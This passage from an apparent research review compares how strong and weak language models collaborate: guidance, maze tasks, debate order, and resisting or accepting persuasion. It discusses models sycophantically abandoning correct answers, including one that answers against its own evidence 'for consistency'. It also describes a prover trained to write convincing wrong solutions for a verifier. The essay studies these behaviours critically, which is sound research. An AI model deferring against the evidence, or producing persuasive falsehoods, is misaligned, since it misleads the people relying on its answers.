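Compared with guidance from another weak model, adaptive guidance from a strong model helped Llama much more than Qwen. Qwen solved 60% of the maths problems with either strong model as its guide, one problem more than with another Qwen. Llama scored 62% with GPT-4o and 74% with Claude, up from 46% with another Llama.

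On MBPP, adaptive guidance did no better than a simple prompt to reason step by step. Almost all of its 7-point gain came from the pair of GPT-4o and Qwen, which rose from 20% to 44%, while the other pairs gained 2 points or nothing. The step-by-step prompt alone brought GPT-4o and Qwen to 40%.

The strong–weak pairs always averaged below two copies of a strong model, although retrieval came close on routing. The fix therefore only partly makes up for a weak solver, and it requires several messages from an expensive model for each problem.

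### Other explanations for the gain

The baseline for these gains is unclear. Wang and colleagues describe "no guidance" as a single agent working alone, but all 12 of its scores exactly match those of the strong–weak pairs in their first experiment, where the strong model did give guidance. If the scores come from pairs, the weak model was never tested alone, and adaptive guidance might only partly make up for the harm done by ordinary guidance. If they come from single weak models, the first experiment provides no evidence about strong guides.

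The step-by-step baseline has the same problem. It is also supposed to be a single agent, but it has a separate score for each pair. Llama's GSM8K score is 56% in its pair with GPT-4o and 46% in its pair with Claude, and Qwen's MBPP scores are 40% and 26%. If the weak model really worked alone in both cases, its score varied by 10 to 14 points between runs with the same kind of prompt, which is more than the average gap between strong–weak and weak–weak pairs.

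Repeated attempts could account for much of the improvement. The adaptive system lets the weak model try again until the strong model approves its answer, and on GSM8K the pairs used between 2.5 and 2.9 rounds on average. Suppose a weak model is right 45% of the time, each attempt is independent, and the strong model recognises every correct answer. Two attempts would then solve

1 − 0.55² ≈ 70%

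of the problems, slightly more than the 69% that the system reached with retrieval. No advice is needed for this, only the message that the last answer was wrong.

Real attempts aren't independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. On MBPP, the same calculation predicts 60%, well above the 43.5% the system achieved. Retries are therefore unlikely to work as well as the calculation suggests, but a fair baseline would still include the same number of attempts and the same check by the strong model.

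The strong model may also give the answer away. Even light guidance includes corrections, and a weak model that copies a corrected number gets the problem right without following the reasoning. Testing the weak model on a similar new problem, without help, would show whether it had learned anything.

Most importantly, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of simplification. A weak model that seems confused receives more steps and more examples, so it has more text to read. If this helps, it may be because the strong model has solved more of the problem, not because the weak model has less to process. A test of simplification would give the weak model plain and complex versions of the same correct solution, with the same calculations in both, and allow one attempt.

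The gains from retrieval are doubtful too. On the routing problems, GPT-4o and Qwen gained 14.1 points when the system could retrieve past solutions, but it did so in only 3.33% of cases. If that is the share of problems, retrieval could have raised the average score by at most 3.33 points, even if it turned worthless routes into perfect ones, so most of the gain must have come from something else, such as variation between runs on 20 problems. Wang and colleagues instead take the result as a sign that retrieval was well targeted.

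How the models divide the work may matter more than how the advice is worded. In a second set of tests, one model wrote the MBPP code and another checked and improved it. Accuracy was 73.0% without adaptive guidance and 92.0% with guidance and retrieval, compared with 36.5% and 46.0% in the main experiment. If the strong model did the improving, the final code was partly its own work. Who writes first can also matter, as Davidson and colleagues found when a strong model wrote the opening message.

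### Writing for a weaker reader

An older study, *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023), compared adapted and ordinary explanations more directly, and the difference was small. Ordinary explanations from a stronger model helped a weaker one. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the small Flan-T5-Large scored 58% with its own explanations and 63% with those of the larger Flan-T5-XL. The gain was about 8 points when the gap between the models was much wider, with LLaMA-65B explaining to LLaMA-7B.

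To adapt the explanations, Saha and colleagues showed the larger model examples in which a human explanation had corrected one of the smaller model's mistakes. This raised accuracy by about 2 more points for Flan-T5 and 2.4 more for LLaMA, though the LLaMA gain wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.09).

Choosing which questions to explain had a larger effect. In one test, the larger model used the correct answers to predict where an explanation would help most. The smaller model scored 71% when it received explanations for 40% of the questions, but only 63% when it received them for all. The larger model was sometimes wrong, so its explanations could mislead the smaller model on questions it would otherwise have got right. A real system doesn't have the correct answers. When the larger model had to use its own answers to make the predictions, explaining the 20% of questions it ranked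 highest gave a score within a point of explaining them all.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) later tried to train a strong model to write more clearly. They first trained a model only to get school maths problems right. Its accuracy rose, but people given 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on. Late in training, many solutions were almost unintelligible even though their answers were right. This is some of the better evidence that a strong model's writing can be a problem for its readers, although the readers here were people and their task was to find errors.

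The proposed remedy is a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier. The prover sometimes has to write a correct solution and sometimes a wrong one that looks correct. The verifier learns to tell them apart, and the prover earns a reward when it plays its assigned role and convinces the verifier. Over several rounds, the correct solutions also became easier for people to check.

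Training the model to write more clearly made it less accurate. It solved about 60% of the problems, while a model trained only for correctness solved about 80%. Training worked with verifiers that had used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable with verifiers that had used only a ten-thousandth. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very weak model may be unable to check a solution however clearly it is written. If the same is true of following advice, rewording by GPT-4o could do little to help a model like Qwen2.5-0.5B on hard problems.

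The loss of accuracy seems avoidable if one model solves the problem and another rewrites the solution. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a solver only for correctness, then a separate "translator" to put its solutions into a form that a small verifier could check, without changing the answer. On 1,024 school maths problems, accuracy was 57.0% before translation and 56.9% after. A single model trained to do both jobs scored 22.3%.

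The translated solutions became shorter and more structured over the rounds, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found them clearer. Their small model also only judged finished solutions, so their results don't show whether reading a translated solution would help a weak model solve more problems itself, which is what matters for the guided pairs.

### Would shorter messages help?

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) found that longer reasoning was usually more useful to a weak reader, which suggests that overload is not the main problem and that shortening the guidance may not help. The study collected over 84,000 pieces of reasoning by 12 models on maths, science and logic questions. Two weak models, Llama-3.2-1B and Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, read opening sections of different lengths from each piece and tried to finish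 the problem. The study measured usefulness as the weak models' average accuracy across those lengths.

Longer reasoning tended to be more useful (a correlation of 0.68), while reasoning from more accurate strong models tended to be less useful (−0.39). OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12, at 81%, and wrote fairly concisely, but its reasoning ranked 11th for usefulness. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 70%, and its long, repetitive reasoning ranked first. One likely reason is that a concise model leaves out steps that another strong model could fill in but a weak one can't. This would also fit the results from Gong and colleagues' pipeline, where Kimi's long drafts often helped GPT-4o-mini even when the drafts' answers were wrong.

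These are correlations among 12 models that differ in many ways, so they don't show that lengthening a given message would help. Some of the effect might also come from reasoning that states the answer early. To check this, Roytburg and colleagues left out the parts in which the correct answer had already appeared, and the models' ranking stayed much the same.

The best evidence for shorter text comes from training. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found that models with 3 billion parameters or fewer learned more from short, simple reasoning than from long reasoning or the output of much larger models. *CoT-Valve* (2025) suggests that solutions can also be too short. It trained Llama-3.2-1B on solutions of different lengths that all led to the same answers. Accuracy was 43.8% with the shortest solutions, which averaged 116 tokens (words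 or pieces of words), 57.0% with solutions of 280 tokens, and 52.5% with the longest, at 497 tokens. Learning from thousands of examples is different from reading one message, so neither result shows how to write advice for a model that is already trained.

Which steps a message contains may matter more than how many. *Hint Tuning* (2026) gave a model more and more steps from a longer piece of reasoning. On 68% to 75% of the problems, success didn't increase steadily, and the model sometimes failed with more steps after succeeding with fewer. The paper concludes that a few key steps provide most of the benefit and that extra ones can distract. Some of this variation is probably random, since models often give different answers to the same prompt.

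*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that longer hints came with smaller gains in accuracy, but the small models in that study wrote their own hints. The long hints were often repetitive, contained made-up claims or strayed from the problem. They failed because of these flaws, so the result is little evidence about long messages from a strong model that are correct throughout.

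## Does it matter which model leads the exchange?

The model that writes first can also determine how both models describe a problem, and an unclear start can be hard to correct. Davidson and colleagues studied this with a maze in which each of two agents lacked half of the map. They tested 32 models alone and with copies of themselves, then paired some with different models.

### Half a map each

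The maze is a 6-by-6 grid in which about 30% of the cells are walls, and the shortest route to the goal averages 7 to 9 steps. The agents' two maps together show every cell. The agents take turns writing messages, for at most 50 turns, and a move counts only when both have agreed to it. They get no guidance on how to describe positions or moves. Afterwards, GPT-4.1 extracts the agreed route from the conversation, and a program checks it against the full maze.

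The score measures how much of the way the agents got:

score = (*a* − *b*)/*a*

Here *a* is the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and *b* is the distance remaining from the agents' last valid position. If the shortest route has 8 steps and the agents stop 2 steps from the goal, they score (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. Agents that end further from the goal than they started get a negative score. Unlike the success rate, this score gives credit for partial progress. Two copies of GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.39 but reached the goal in only 1% of runs.

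The solo baseline gives one model both half-maps, so it tests maze-solving without collaboration. Most models could solve at least part of the maze alone, and almost all did worse when working with a copy of themselves, so a weaker partner can't explain the loss. Some of the loss may come from a lone model being able to review its route before submitting it, which made the solo test easier.

The loss was especially large for distilled models, which are small models trained to reproduce a bigger model's output. GPT-5 scored 0.99 when paired with a copy of itself, while the distilled GPT-5-nano scored 0.38.

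### Strong and weak models together

Half of the models solved the fully visible maze almost every time, so that test hardly separates them. In this task, the stronger model of a pair is therefore the one that scored higher with its own copy. These are some of the pairs, with at least 50 runs in each order:

| Stronger model | Weaker model | Stronger with its copy | Weaker with its copy | Stronger opens | Weaker opens |
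|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| o3 | GPT-4.1 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Grok-3-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Grok-3-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Grok-3 | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
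| GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.15 higher when o3 opened the exchange, a difference of about four standard errors. They reached the goal in 52% of runs when o3 opened and 31% when GPT-4.1-mini did.

Davidson and colleagues report results for 33 mixed pairs, with each model taking a turn at opening. When the stronger model opened, the score was higher in 25 pairs, the same in two and lower in six. On average, having the stronger model open added 0.07 to the score and about 9 percentage points to the success rate.

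GPT-5-mini and the weaker GPT-4.1 are a large exception. They reached the goal in 54% of runs when GPT-4.1 opened but in only 36% when GPT-5-mini did. Opening didn't help Gemini 2.5 Pro either. It tends to write short messages, and when it opened an exchange with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite it scored 0.54, compared with 0.71 for the weaker but wordier Gemini 2.5 Flash. A capable model is probably a good opener only if it explains what it sees.

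Mixed pairs rarely beat the stronger model paired with its own copy. Davidson and colleagues find this surprising because the stronger model could veto any bad move. But it can only veto moves it recognises as bad, and half of the map is hidden from it. If its partner wrongly reports that a hidden cell is open, it can't check. Even copies of the same model made such mistakes. In one conversation between two copies of Grok-3, one reported a cell as open although its own map didn't show it.

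Grok-3-mini kept most of its high score with several weaker partners, and it challenged their mistakes. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Flash objected that the next cell was a wall. Grok-3-mini replied that the map Gemini had shared showed the cell as open, and Gemini admitted it had misread its own map. But objecting wasn't enough with every partner. When GPT-4.1-mini led the exchange, it and Grok-3-mini scored only 0.42 together, barely more than two copies of GPT-4.1-mini.

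Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better together than either did with a copy of itself, at least when Gemini opened. The 95% confidence intervals barely overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. Claude's low score with its copy also understates its ability. The two copies sometimes split up to explore the maze separately, which the grading program counted as a failure, or kept asking each other to confirm a move they had already agreed on.

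Some pairs of weak models did worse than either model did when paired with a copy of itself. The shortfall was small for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It was much larger for GPT-4.1-mini and Grok-3 when GPT-4.1-mini opened: they scored 0.16 and never reached the goal. When Grok-3 opened, the two matched their usual scores.

### What the opening message settles

In Davidson and colleagues' example, o3 opened by listing every cell of its map with row and column numbers, counting from the top left. It then asked about its partner's location and the hidden cells next to the start. GPT-4.1-mini opened by explaining the symbols around the start and asking what its partner saw. It gave no coordinates and didn't share the rest of its map.

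Without an agreed coordinate system, the same numbers can refer to different cells. In the conversation between the two copies of Grok-3, one wrote coordinates as row then column, and the other read them as column then row. The mismatch did not show at first because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in either order.

A strong model that writes second may not correct an imprecise opening. In another example, GPT-4.1-mini proposed moving right "to reveal more of the maze". o3 agreed, suggested coordinates, and proposed one more step to the right, but it didn't lay out its map as it had when it went first. Davidson and colleagues call this style imitation. GPT-4.1-mini also imitated o3 when o3 went first, adopting its coordinates and listing cells one by one. These are single conversations chosen as illustrations, but message lengths provide broader support, since on average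 they moved towards the partner's usual length.

GPT-4.1-mini may also have misunderstood the task, because it aimed to "reveal" the maze, and moving never uncovers a hidden cell in this game. The instructions in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), which uses the same kind of maze, tell the agents that they have enough information between them and don't need to explore. A clearer prompt might provide some of the benefit of a strong opener.

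Newer models can fail in the same way. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) describes a run in which two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro shared a 7 by 7 maze. They agreed on one step to the right without combining their maps, then one declared the game finished, and they scored 0.083.

Davidson and colleagues also looked for the pattern in 50 conversations from each of 53 pairings. They scored each conversation on grounding, which means making sure that both sides understand the same thing. GPT-4.1 labelled whether each agent established the start and goal with its partner, shared its map, and tried to merge the two maps. An agent earned one point for each of these. The pair got two more points if it combined the maps at the outset, or one if it did so gradually. They divided the total by the maximum of 8 to get a grounding score from 0 to 1.

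Pairings with higher grounding scores did better in the maze, with a correlation of 0.69. Stronger models score higher on both, so the researchers adjusted for model strength, developer, maze difficulty and message length. A grounding score of 1 rather than 0 still went with a maze score about 0.30 higher. They estimate that 38% of this came from planning more than three moves ahead, which is hard without both maps. Planning ahead had no detectable benefit in conversations with no grounding, but with full grounding it went with a score about 0.24 higher.

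This fits the proposed mechanism but doesn't prove it. The analysis sorts models into only three levels of strength, so a stronger model within a level could be better at both explaining its map and finding a route. Davidson and colleagues calculate that a moderately strong hidden factor could account for the part of the effect that runs through planning. An experiment that changes only the opening message would be better evidence, and relay inference comes close to that.

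### Handing over after the first message

A company whose agent has to work with another company's weak model could pay for a strong model throughout, or only for the opening turns. Davidson and colleagues tested the cheaper option, relay inference, as follows:

1. A strong model opens a conversation with a weak one.
2. The researchers keep the first 2, 4, 6 or 8 turns as they are.
3. A second copy of the weak model takes the strong model's place, with its map and the conversation so far.
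4. The two weak models finish the maze.

They also tested the reverse, in which two weak models begin and the strong one replaces one of them after 2, 4, 6 or 8 turns. The strong model was o3, and the weak ones were GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They ran each combination at least 100 times.

When the swap came after two turns, o3 had written only one message, yet the weak models did much better than without it. o3 had seen only its own half of the map when it wrote that message, so it couldn't have supplied the whole route. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.39 with no help and 0.77 with o3 present throughout. Davidson and colleagues report that relay inference closed much of this gap, but they plot the relay scores without printing the values.

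o3's message may have provided something more useful than a coordinate system. A message like the one in the example gives the weak model half of the maze in a usable form, and many small models never share their maps. The gain could come from this information, from the agreed notation, or from the weak model copying a good example and listing its own cells. Replacing o3's message with a fixed explanation of the coordinates and an instruction for both agents to list their maps would help to separate these explanations. If that worked equally well, the strong model would be unnecessary for this step.

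o3 was less useful as a rescuer. The longer the two weak models had talked before it joined, the less it improved the result, and it struggled to recover after four turns. Davidson and colleagues suggest that o3 picks up the weak models' style from the conversation. The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. Stepping into a wall ends the game, so if the weak models have already agreed on an illegal move, no later message can undo it. Looking only at conversations with no illegal move before the swap would show how much of the problem is imitation.

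*SOMA* (2026) proposes a similar handover for ordinary conversations with a chatbot. A large model handles the early turns, and a smaller one takes over as long as the conversation stays close to what those turns covered. The reasoning is that users add most of the new material near the beginning.

### Speaking order in debate

The order in which models speak can matter even when every model reads the whole question. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had one strong model debate two copies of a weak one. The models spoke one after another for four rounds, each reading everything written so far, and a majority vote of their final answers decided the result. The study tested ten combinations of models on 798 multiple-choice questions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash as the strong model.

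| | Accuracy | Disputes won by the strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 41.3% | |
| Strong model alone | 62.3% | |
| Debate, strong model last | 66.4% | 58.8% |
| Debate, strong model first | 68.8% | 79.8% |

The last column covers questions that the strong and weak models answered differently when working alone, and where the debate ended with one of those two answers. When the strong model spoke first, the share of these questions that ended with its answer rose by 21 points, but the team's accuracy rose by only 2.3 points. That accuracy gain is small but well established, at about five standard errors across the 40 combinations of models and benchmarks.

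A strong model that speaks last has already read two other answers, so it never gives an independent one in the debate. It may lose influence partly by deferring to the other models, but the comparison of speaking orders doesn't establish the cause. When Xu and colleagues told it to resist changing its answer without strong counter-evidence, accuracy in that order rose by 1.6 points, recovering part of the loss from speaking last. *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026) found a similar advantage to speaking first in two-sided debates, where the agent that started won more often than chance whichever side it argued.

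Debates in either speaking order did better than the strong model alone, so the weak models did no overall harm in this experiment. But the comparison gave debate an advantage, because a lone model answered once and had to explain itself very briefly, while a debate produced twelve messages in which to notice a mistake.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, seem to have found the opposite, that later positions are better. In their debates, ten copies of one model answered separately, then each read the others' answers in a single text and revised its own. The researchers used the answer key to put correct answers at either the beginning or the end of that text.

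Putting correct answers last, rather than using an arbitrary fixed order, raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on a logic benchmark from 41.2% to 64.0%. GPT-4o-mini improved less, from 87.2% to 90.4%. The average gain across nine models and three benchmarks was about 8 points. Wrong answers also had more influence when they came late. In a test on three selected questions, about 20 wrong answers placed after 40 correct ones could change half of the outcomes.

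The two results are compatible because order has different effects in the two setups. In Zhang and Liu's debates, the researchers arrange finished answers, so position affects only how a reader weighs them, and the most recent ones seem to count for more. When models take turns, an early message also affects what the others write. A strong model that speaks first may lose a little influence because later messages are more recent, but gain more because its partners build on what it wrote.

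Zhang and Liu's experiment also provides little evidence about unequal models, since all ten agents were copies of the same model. New questions come without an answer key, so Zhang and colleagues also tried placing the most common answer last, which gained about 2 points on average. In a team of one strong and two weak models, this rule would often give the best position to a mistake that the weak models share.

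### How far the maze results carry over

Order probably matters most when each model has information the other needs. Having the stronger model open added about 9 points to the success rate in the mazes but only 2.3 points to accuracy in Xu, Hooi and Qiao's debates. The models and tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but a smaller effect makes sense when both models start with the same text and the answer options are already labeled with letters.

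Having the strong model go first also doesn't help if the weak model can't do the remaining work. In Wang and colleagues' guidance experiments, pairs did badly when a very small model had to write the answer, even though the strong model had outlined the solution first. The weak models in the relay experiment could already solve at least part of a maze alone, and they needed a common description of the problem more than new ability.

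The closest real case may be two coding agents that can each open only some of a project's files. They have to agree on folder names, package versions and shared conventions before their work fits together. Davidson and colleagues expect collaboration to be harder there than in a maze, though they didn't test this. But coding agents can discover a misunderstanding by running their code, whereas an agent in the maze learns of a wrong turn only if its partner mentions it. A bad start could therefore be easier to repair in programming, if the agents run the combined code early enough.

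## Can instructions or training stop a strong model from giving up correct answers?

A strong model that answers first can still abandon a correct answer when its partner disagrees. The simplest remedy is an instruction, which doesn't require changing the models or the order of their turns. Wynn and colleagues told every agent in their debates to maximise its total payoff, with a fixed amount for each correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. The idea came from political surveys, in which people give less partisan answers to factual questions when they are paid for correct answers.

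Promising a payoff did not significantly reduce harmful flips, and in many cases they became more common. The new prompt also dropped the request to treat the others' reasoning as advice, which, if anything, should have made flips rarer. But the prompt still asked for an updated answer, and promising a payoff would not prevent random changes.

Offering a model a payoff for correct answers is also unlikely to help much because a model convinced by a wrong argument maximises its expected payoff by switching to the wrong answer. The instruction could help only a model that still thinks its own answer is more likely to be correct but gives it up to agree with the other model.

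### Evidence first, or step by step

In the pipeline experiments of Gong and colleagues, the downstream model had evidence of its own, so an instruction could tell it what to trust. One version of the prompt said that the evidence took precedence over the upstream model's draft. The table shows how many correct answers each model lost on HotpotQA questions for which the draft was wrong:

| Downstream model | Ordinary prompt | Evidence takes precedence |
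|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17 of 64 (26.6%) | 16 of 64 (25.0%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10 of 64 (15.6%) | 7 of 64 (10.9%) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3 of 70 (4.3%) | 4 of 70 (5.7%) |

In total, the models lost 30 answers with the ordinary prompt and 27 with the instruction. The instruction may have helped slightly, especially with DeepSeek, but most of the losses remained. General warnings don't seem to do much either. The standard prompt for the database questions in BIRD already said that the draft might be wrong and should be corrected if needed, yet Kimi lost almost a third of its correct answers there. Warnings worked best when they named the specific conflict between the draft and the evidence, but writing such a warning requires someone to have found the error already.

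Asking for step-by-step reasoning had mixed results. On MuSiQue, GPT-4o-mini followed the wrong draft in 9 of 9 cases with or without it. Kimi followed the wrong draft in 14 of 15 cases without step-by-step reasoning and 10 of 18 with it. On the 11 questions that qualified under both prompts, Kimi's rate fell from 91% to 45%. On HotpotQA, the rate changed by 2 points or less for three of four models and rose from 15% to 32% for GPT-5.4. None of the HotpotQA changes was statistically significant.

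Reasoning worked much better against errors that researchers had planted. On HotpotQA, it cut the rate at which DeepSeek followed planted errors from 45% to 9%, and Kimi's rate from 15% to 1%. Errors that an upstream model makes by itself are probably harder to catch because they tend to be misreadings that can also tempt a careful reader of the same passages.

The written reasoning suggests two failures. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4 often ignored the request, writing no real reasoning in 76% and 87%, respectively, of the cases in which they gave up a correct answer. DeepSeek and Kimi did reason and cited relevant evidence in almost every case, but followed the draft anyway. One question asked which of two directors, Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter, is from the US. DeepSeek noted that Wang was born in Hong Kong and Richter in Connecticut, remarked that the draft "oddly picks Wayne Wang", and then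 also answered Wang "for consistency".

### A task in which explicit instructions helped

Explicit instructions had a much larger effect in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), a study of cooperation. Ten copies of one model each held some pieces of information and had to complete tasks that required pieces held by others. Sending information cost nothing, and every agent's prompt included an instruction to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 completed only 34 tasks in 20 rounds, compared with 204 for a simple program that always asked, shared and submitted at the first opportunity.

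The researchers then put the best policy in the prompt, telling the models to request everything they needed, send what others requested, and submit each task as soon as they could. GPT-5-mini went from 79 tasks to 157, DeepSeek-R1 from 94 to 166, and o3 from 34 to 63. A small bonus for each piece shared helped o3 more, raising its total to 100.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that explicit policies help models limited by competence, while bonuses help models limited by unwillingness to share. Their data fit this only loosely. To separate the two problems, they had software automatically request information in one condition and supply it in another. GPT-5-mini reached 95% of the maximum when the software supplied information but only 19% when the model had to share it, so its main problem was sharing. It still gained the most tasks from the explicit policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite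 pattern, reaching 26% when the software supplied information and 86% when the model had to share it, but it gained only 13 tasks from the policy.

The sharing task differs from debate because the right action is known in advance and is the same every time. An agent can follow "send what others request" without judging whether anyone is right, but a debater can follow "keep your answer if it is correct" only if it can already tell whether its answer is correct. This difference could also explain why a bonus changed behaviour in the sharing task while a payoff for correct answers did not in debates, since an agent in the sharing task knows exactly how to earn the bonus.

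### The price of never changing an answer

A prompt could simply forbid a strong model to change its answer. That would prevent every harmful flip, but it would also prevent every correction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the strong model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly alone and its weaker partner 60. On 25 questions only the strong model is right, and on 5 only the partner is. These are the strong model's results under four ways of responding to disagreement:

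| Response to disagreement | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Switches 40% of the time, right or wrong | 10 | 2 | 72 |
| Gives up 8% of right answers, accepts 80% of corrections | 2 | 4 | 82 |
| Always adopts the partner's answer | 25 | 5 | 60 |

The change in the strong model's score is

5 × *c* − 25 × *h*

where *c* is the probability that it accepts a correction and *h* the probability that it gives up a correct answer. Listening pays only if *c* is more than five times *h*. Otherwise the strong model does better by ignoring its partner, and the partner is a waste of money.

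A model that never changes its answers misses out on much more when its partner is equally accurate. If each model were the only one right on 12 questions, the model that never changes would still score 80, but the selective model in the third row would score almost 89. How firmly a model should hold to its answers therefore depends on the gap in accuracy between the two.

### Can a prompt make a model selective?

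*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) measured both sides of this trade-off in 23 open-weight models. Each model answered alone, then again after reading that several other models, whose responses were scripted, unanimously preferred a different answer. Resistance was the share of correct answers the model kept when the group was wrong, and receptivity was the share of wrong answers it corrected when the group was right.

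Without any countermeasure, models gave up 22.8% of their correct answers on MMLU when a group unanimously backed a wrong one, 54.8% on the science questions of GPQA and 71.0% on the short factual questions of SimpleQA. The researchers tried five instructions that asked for an immediate answer. All five produced roughly the same trade-off, in which more resistance meant less receptivity. This was true even of an instruction to favour neither side and to change an answer only for a reason the model could name.

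The most effective published prompt, Reflection, raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points but lowered receptivity by 15.3. It could still help a strong model with a weak partner. In the invented example, it would save about 2 of the 25 correct answers at risk and forgo about 0.8 of the 5 corrections, for a net gain of 1.2. With an equally good partner, it would save 0.9 correct answers and forgo 1.8 corrections. These figures assume that the prompt has the same effects with a single partner as with a unanimous group, but the effects would probably be smaller.

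Letting the models reason step by step was the only method that improved both resistance and receptivity. On MMLU subjects in which the models could usually work out the answer, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On GPQA and SimpleQA, it raised one and lowered the other, as the other methods did. This fits the mixed results in Gong and colleagues' pipeline. Reasoning gives the model something to check a message against, but only if it reasons correctly, and it can't recover facts the model has forgotten, such as a date.

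A prompt can also include information about the other agents. In the experiment by Kasprova and colleagues, accuracy rose when agents saw ratings of each other's sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a claim for the sake of agreement. One measure counted how often an agent endorsed a user's wrong claim despite privately disagreeing with it. A model can use such ratings to decide whose agreement to discount, and a general instruction to stand firm doesn't give it that information. But the pressure in that experiment came from a user's false claim, so the gain may not carry over to an honest mistake by a weak partner.

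### Peacemakers and troublemakers

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, tested firmness in mixed pairs. They wrote eight personas, ranging from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently and readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that seeks agreement even if accuracy suffers. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B then debated for five rounds under every combination of personas.

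On CommonsenseQA, Qwen scored 85.5% alone and Llama 85.0%, so neither was much weaker than the other. Together they scored 81.0% with no persona, and from 79.0% to 82.1% across 81 combinations of personas. The best score came when both were troublemakers, but it was still 3.4 points below Qwen alone. Some of its 1-point gain over the ordinary prompt is probably luck, because it is the highest of 81 scores on the same questions. The paper recommends mixing peacemakers with troublemakers, but this pair did best without a peacemaker.

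Personas mattered more on MMLU-Pro, where Llama was clearly weaker (62.9% against 66.5%). The best and worst combinations differed by 5.9 points. Making models more agreeable can therefore lower accuracy substantially, but there is less evidence that making them firmer than usual raises it much.

Adding a judge had a larger effect than any persona. When another call to Qwen chose between the two debaters' answers, the mixed pair's accuracy rose from 81.0% to 86.5% on CommonsenseQA and from 65.8% to 72.3% on MMLU-Pro, above Qwen alone on both. The judge's persona made little difference. Some of the gain may come from settling ties, since two debaters who still disagree have no majority. Using Qwen as the judge also lets the stronger model decide the final answer.

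Yao and colleagues report that agents with higher sycophancy scores abandoned correct answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90. This is weaker evidence that sycophancy was the cause than it seems, because the two measures overlap. GPT-5-mini based the sycophancy scores partly on whether agents had changed their answers to match another agent's. *CONSENSAGENT*, by Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang, addresses the same behaviour by optimising the agents' prompts. Yao and colleagues object that this approach treats agreement purely as a fault, although agents can also adopt correct answers by agreeing with each other.

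### Training on good and bad persuasion

Training can show a model many cases of both kinds. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, introduced this approach as persuasion-balanced training. They generated the examples from conversations between two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, about trivia questions:

1. Both models answer a question independently.
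2. They take turns to reply. At each turn, a model writes several alternative replies under different instructions. A persuader argues from logic, emotion or its own credibility, and a listener either tends to agree or refuses to.
3. Each alternative starts its own branch, so the conversation grows into a tree. A branch ends when the models agree or after four turns.
4. Every reply receives a score, which is one point if its answer is correct plus the scores of all the replies that follow from it.
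5. When two alternative replies at the same point give different answers, the one with the higher score becomes the good example and the other the bad one.

Suppose one model correctly answers that the singer was Shirley Bassey, and the other objects that it was Paul McCartney. A reply that sticks with Bassey earns a point for being correct and more for any correct answers it leads to, while a reply that gives in scores lower. If the first model had been wrong, giving in would have scored higher. The same procedure therefore produces examples of both resisting bad persuasion and accepting good persuasion.

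The model first learns to imitate the good replies. Preference training then raises the probability of each good reply relative to its bad alternative. Since examples of resistance were more common, the researchers discarded some to balance the two kinds. They also trained versions on only one kind. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-70B on new trivia dialogues, half of which tried to talk the model out of a correct answer and half out of a wrong one:

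| Training | Correct answers kept | Corrections accepted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

A model trained only on examples of resistance can succeed by always disagreeing, so the training does not reward recognizing when the other side is right. For the 70B model, this training also failed to protect correct answers, because in some runs the model began refusing to answer questions. Training only on acceptance has the reverse problem, because the model can succeed by always agreeing.

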